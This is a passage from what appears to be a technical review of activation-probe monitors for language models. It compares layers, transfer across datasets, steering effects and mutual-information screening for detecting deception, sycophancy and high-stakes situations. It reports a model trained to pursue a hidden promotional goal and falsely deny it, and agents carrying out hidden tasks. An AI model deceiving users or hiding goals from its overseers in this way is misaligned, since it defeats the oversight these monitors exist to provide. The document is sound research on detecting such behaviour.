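| High-stakes situations | 20 | 0.993 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) | 19 | 0.976 | 0.879 |

For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 had a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.996, so there was little basis in the training data for choosing between them. The training examples were pairs with the same answer text but different instructions, one to be honest and the other to be deceptive. The best AUROC was 0.992 on a small new dataset with the same structure, but it fell to 0.706 on role-playing scenarios in which the honest and deceptive answers differed.

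Earlier probes on larger models transferred better to some of the same data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues read layer 22 of 80 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and reached 0.964 on the role-playing scenarios. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* used layer 31 of 80, chosen by cross-validated accuracy, and reached about 0.96 on the high-stakes conversations. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible reason. But they cite a direct comparison from the high-stakes study, where the same type of probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one. If size has a similar effect here, it explains only a small part of the gap.

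Hollinsworth and colleagues found much better transfer with more varied training data. They collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model had knowingly stated something false. Most were constructed examples in which another part of the text contradicted the statement. Their probes read six layers, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. Their only selection rule was to drop any layer with a training loss of 0.6 nats or more, and it applied only to their two simpler types of probe. The highest loss was 0.51, so they kept all six layers.

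The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two environments where agents carried out hidden tasks, although neither environment was in the training data. On the largest models, performance in the first environment was still improving at about 153,000 training examples. Every type of probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family, so varied data alone was not enough. The probe's design also mattered for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, where a linear probe averaged over layers scored 0.89 and the two designs that combined layers and tokens scored 0.98.

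They also changed where the probe read. After each of the agent's actions, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything its user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The choice of question changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, but by no more than 0.06 on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters.

Developers can choose a layer by how well a probe on it works on data from new sources. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes a probe for malicious requests that reads the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, partly because late layers had worked well on such data. To compare layers this way, a developer can train a probe on each candidate layer using all but one of the available datasets, test it on the one left out, and repeat for every dataset.

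### Information the model does not use

A probe can read information that has no effect on what the model does. Mutual information cannot show this, because $I(X;Y)$ is the same whether the activation causes the behaviour, the behaviour causes the activation, or both depend on the topic of the prompt. To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the behaviour changes.

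Bajwa and Poesio did this by adding directions to the residual stream. They showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, altered its activations for that transcript, and asked it whether the behaviour was present. They measured the effect as a fraction of the normal difference between transcripts with and without the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best five layers for changing the model's judgement |
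| --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For two of the three behaviours, the best layer for detection came well after the layers where a change had the most effect. The best direction for detection could also differ from the direction with the most effect. For deception, the direction a logistic-regression probe learned detected the behaviour well, but adding it at double strength changed the model's judgement by only 0.13, while adding the difference between the class means changed it by 1.53.

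An effect on the model's judgement does not always carry over to its behaviour. For high-stakes situations in new conversations, adding the mean-difference direction at double strength changed the judgement by 1.34. But when the model wrote its own replies, their average score for the behaviour rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 on a 1–10 scale.

A monitor that only raises alarms can rely on information the model does not use. For example, an activation that reliably accompanies deception can be useful even if it does not cause the deception. Whether the model uses the information matters more if the developer wants to suppress the behaviour by changing the same activation, or to treat an alarm as evidence of what the model believes. It may also matter when the data change. Information that helps produce a behaviour seems more likely to remain linked to it than information about the topic of the training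 examples, although these experiments did not test that.

A poor score can also mean that the label does not match the model's internal state. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to paying customers and to deny having this goal. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials to paying customers at a 2% false-alarm rate. With free users, for whom the model had no such goal in practice, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model does not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. If so, labelling both kinds of denial as lies would make a good sensor appear uninformative.

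### When mutual information is useful anyway

Mutual information is well suited to early screening. An alarm computed from a sensor cannot contain more information about the target than the sensor does, so a sensor with very little information cannot make a good monitor. If the sensor has 0.01 bits of information about a balanced target, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most about 5% of positives. With 0.311 bits, the limit is about 54%. A developer can therefore rule out many candidates before choosing a threshold. But a probe's held-out loss gives only a lower bound on the information, so a poor result rules out that type of probe but not necessarily the sensor.

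The loss is also useful for screening because it uses every test example. With 1,000 negatives, a threshold for 1% false alarms depends on the ten or so with the highest scores. If the monitor catches half of 200 positives, sampling error in the positives alone gives that catch rate a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. A developer with a small test set may therefore do better to shortlist sensors by their loss and then compare only the finalists at a low false-alarm rate.

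The limit that Anwar and colleagues proved applies to adding a sensor, and *Feature Selection via Mutual Information* (2019) gives a similar limit for discarding sensors. If the discarded sensors would add 0.001 nats of information to those that remain, dropping them raises the lowest achievable error rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. That may be acceptable for a balanced target, but the guarantee is useless if only one case in 1,000 is positive, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an error rate of just 0.1%.

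A developer who wants one set of sensors for several targets, such as deception, harmful requests and sycophancy, can combine their labels into a single target. Each sensor's score is then its mutual information with the combined label, which includes any information that depends on combinations of labels. Rare targets have little entropy, so common ones may dominate the score unless the developer gives the rare ones more weight.

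Researchers who control physical sensors have made a stronger claim, that an information measure can stand in for performance on almost any task. The review *Active Sensing for Search and Tracking* (2021) calls this the "near universal proxy" argument and reports that other researchers have formally refuted it. Mutual information may still be a reasonable starting point when the tasks are undecided, but no general theorem guarantees that a sensor chosen this way will do well on all of them.

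The developer may also not have chosen a type of probe yet. Frénay and colleagues point out that mutual information does not depend on a particular classifier and can detect nonlinear relationships, so a developer who uses it to select neurons can keep one they would have rejected using a linear probe. This works best for single neurons and small sets, since exact mutual information differs little between whole layers. For layers, the developer can train several types of probe on each and keep every layer where at least one does well.
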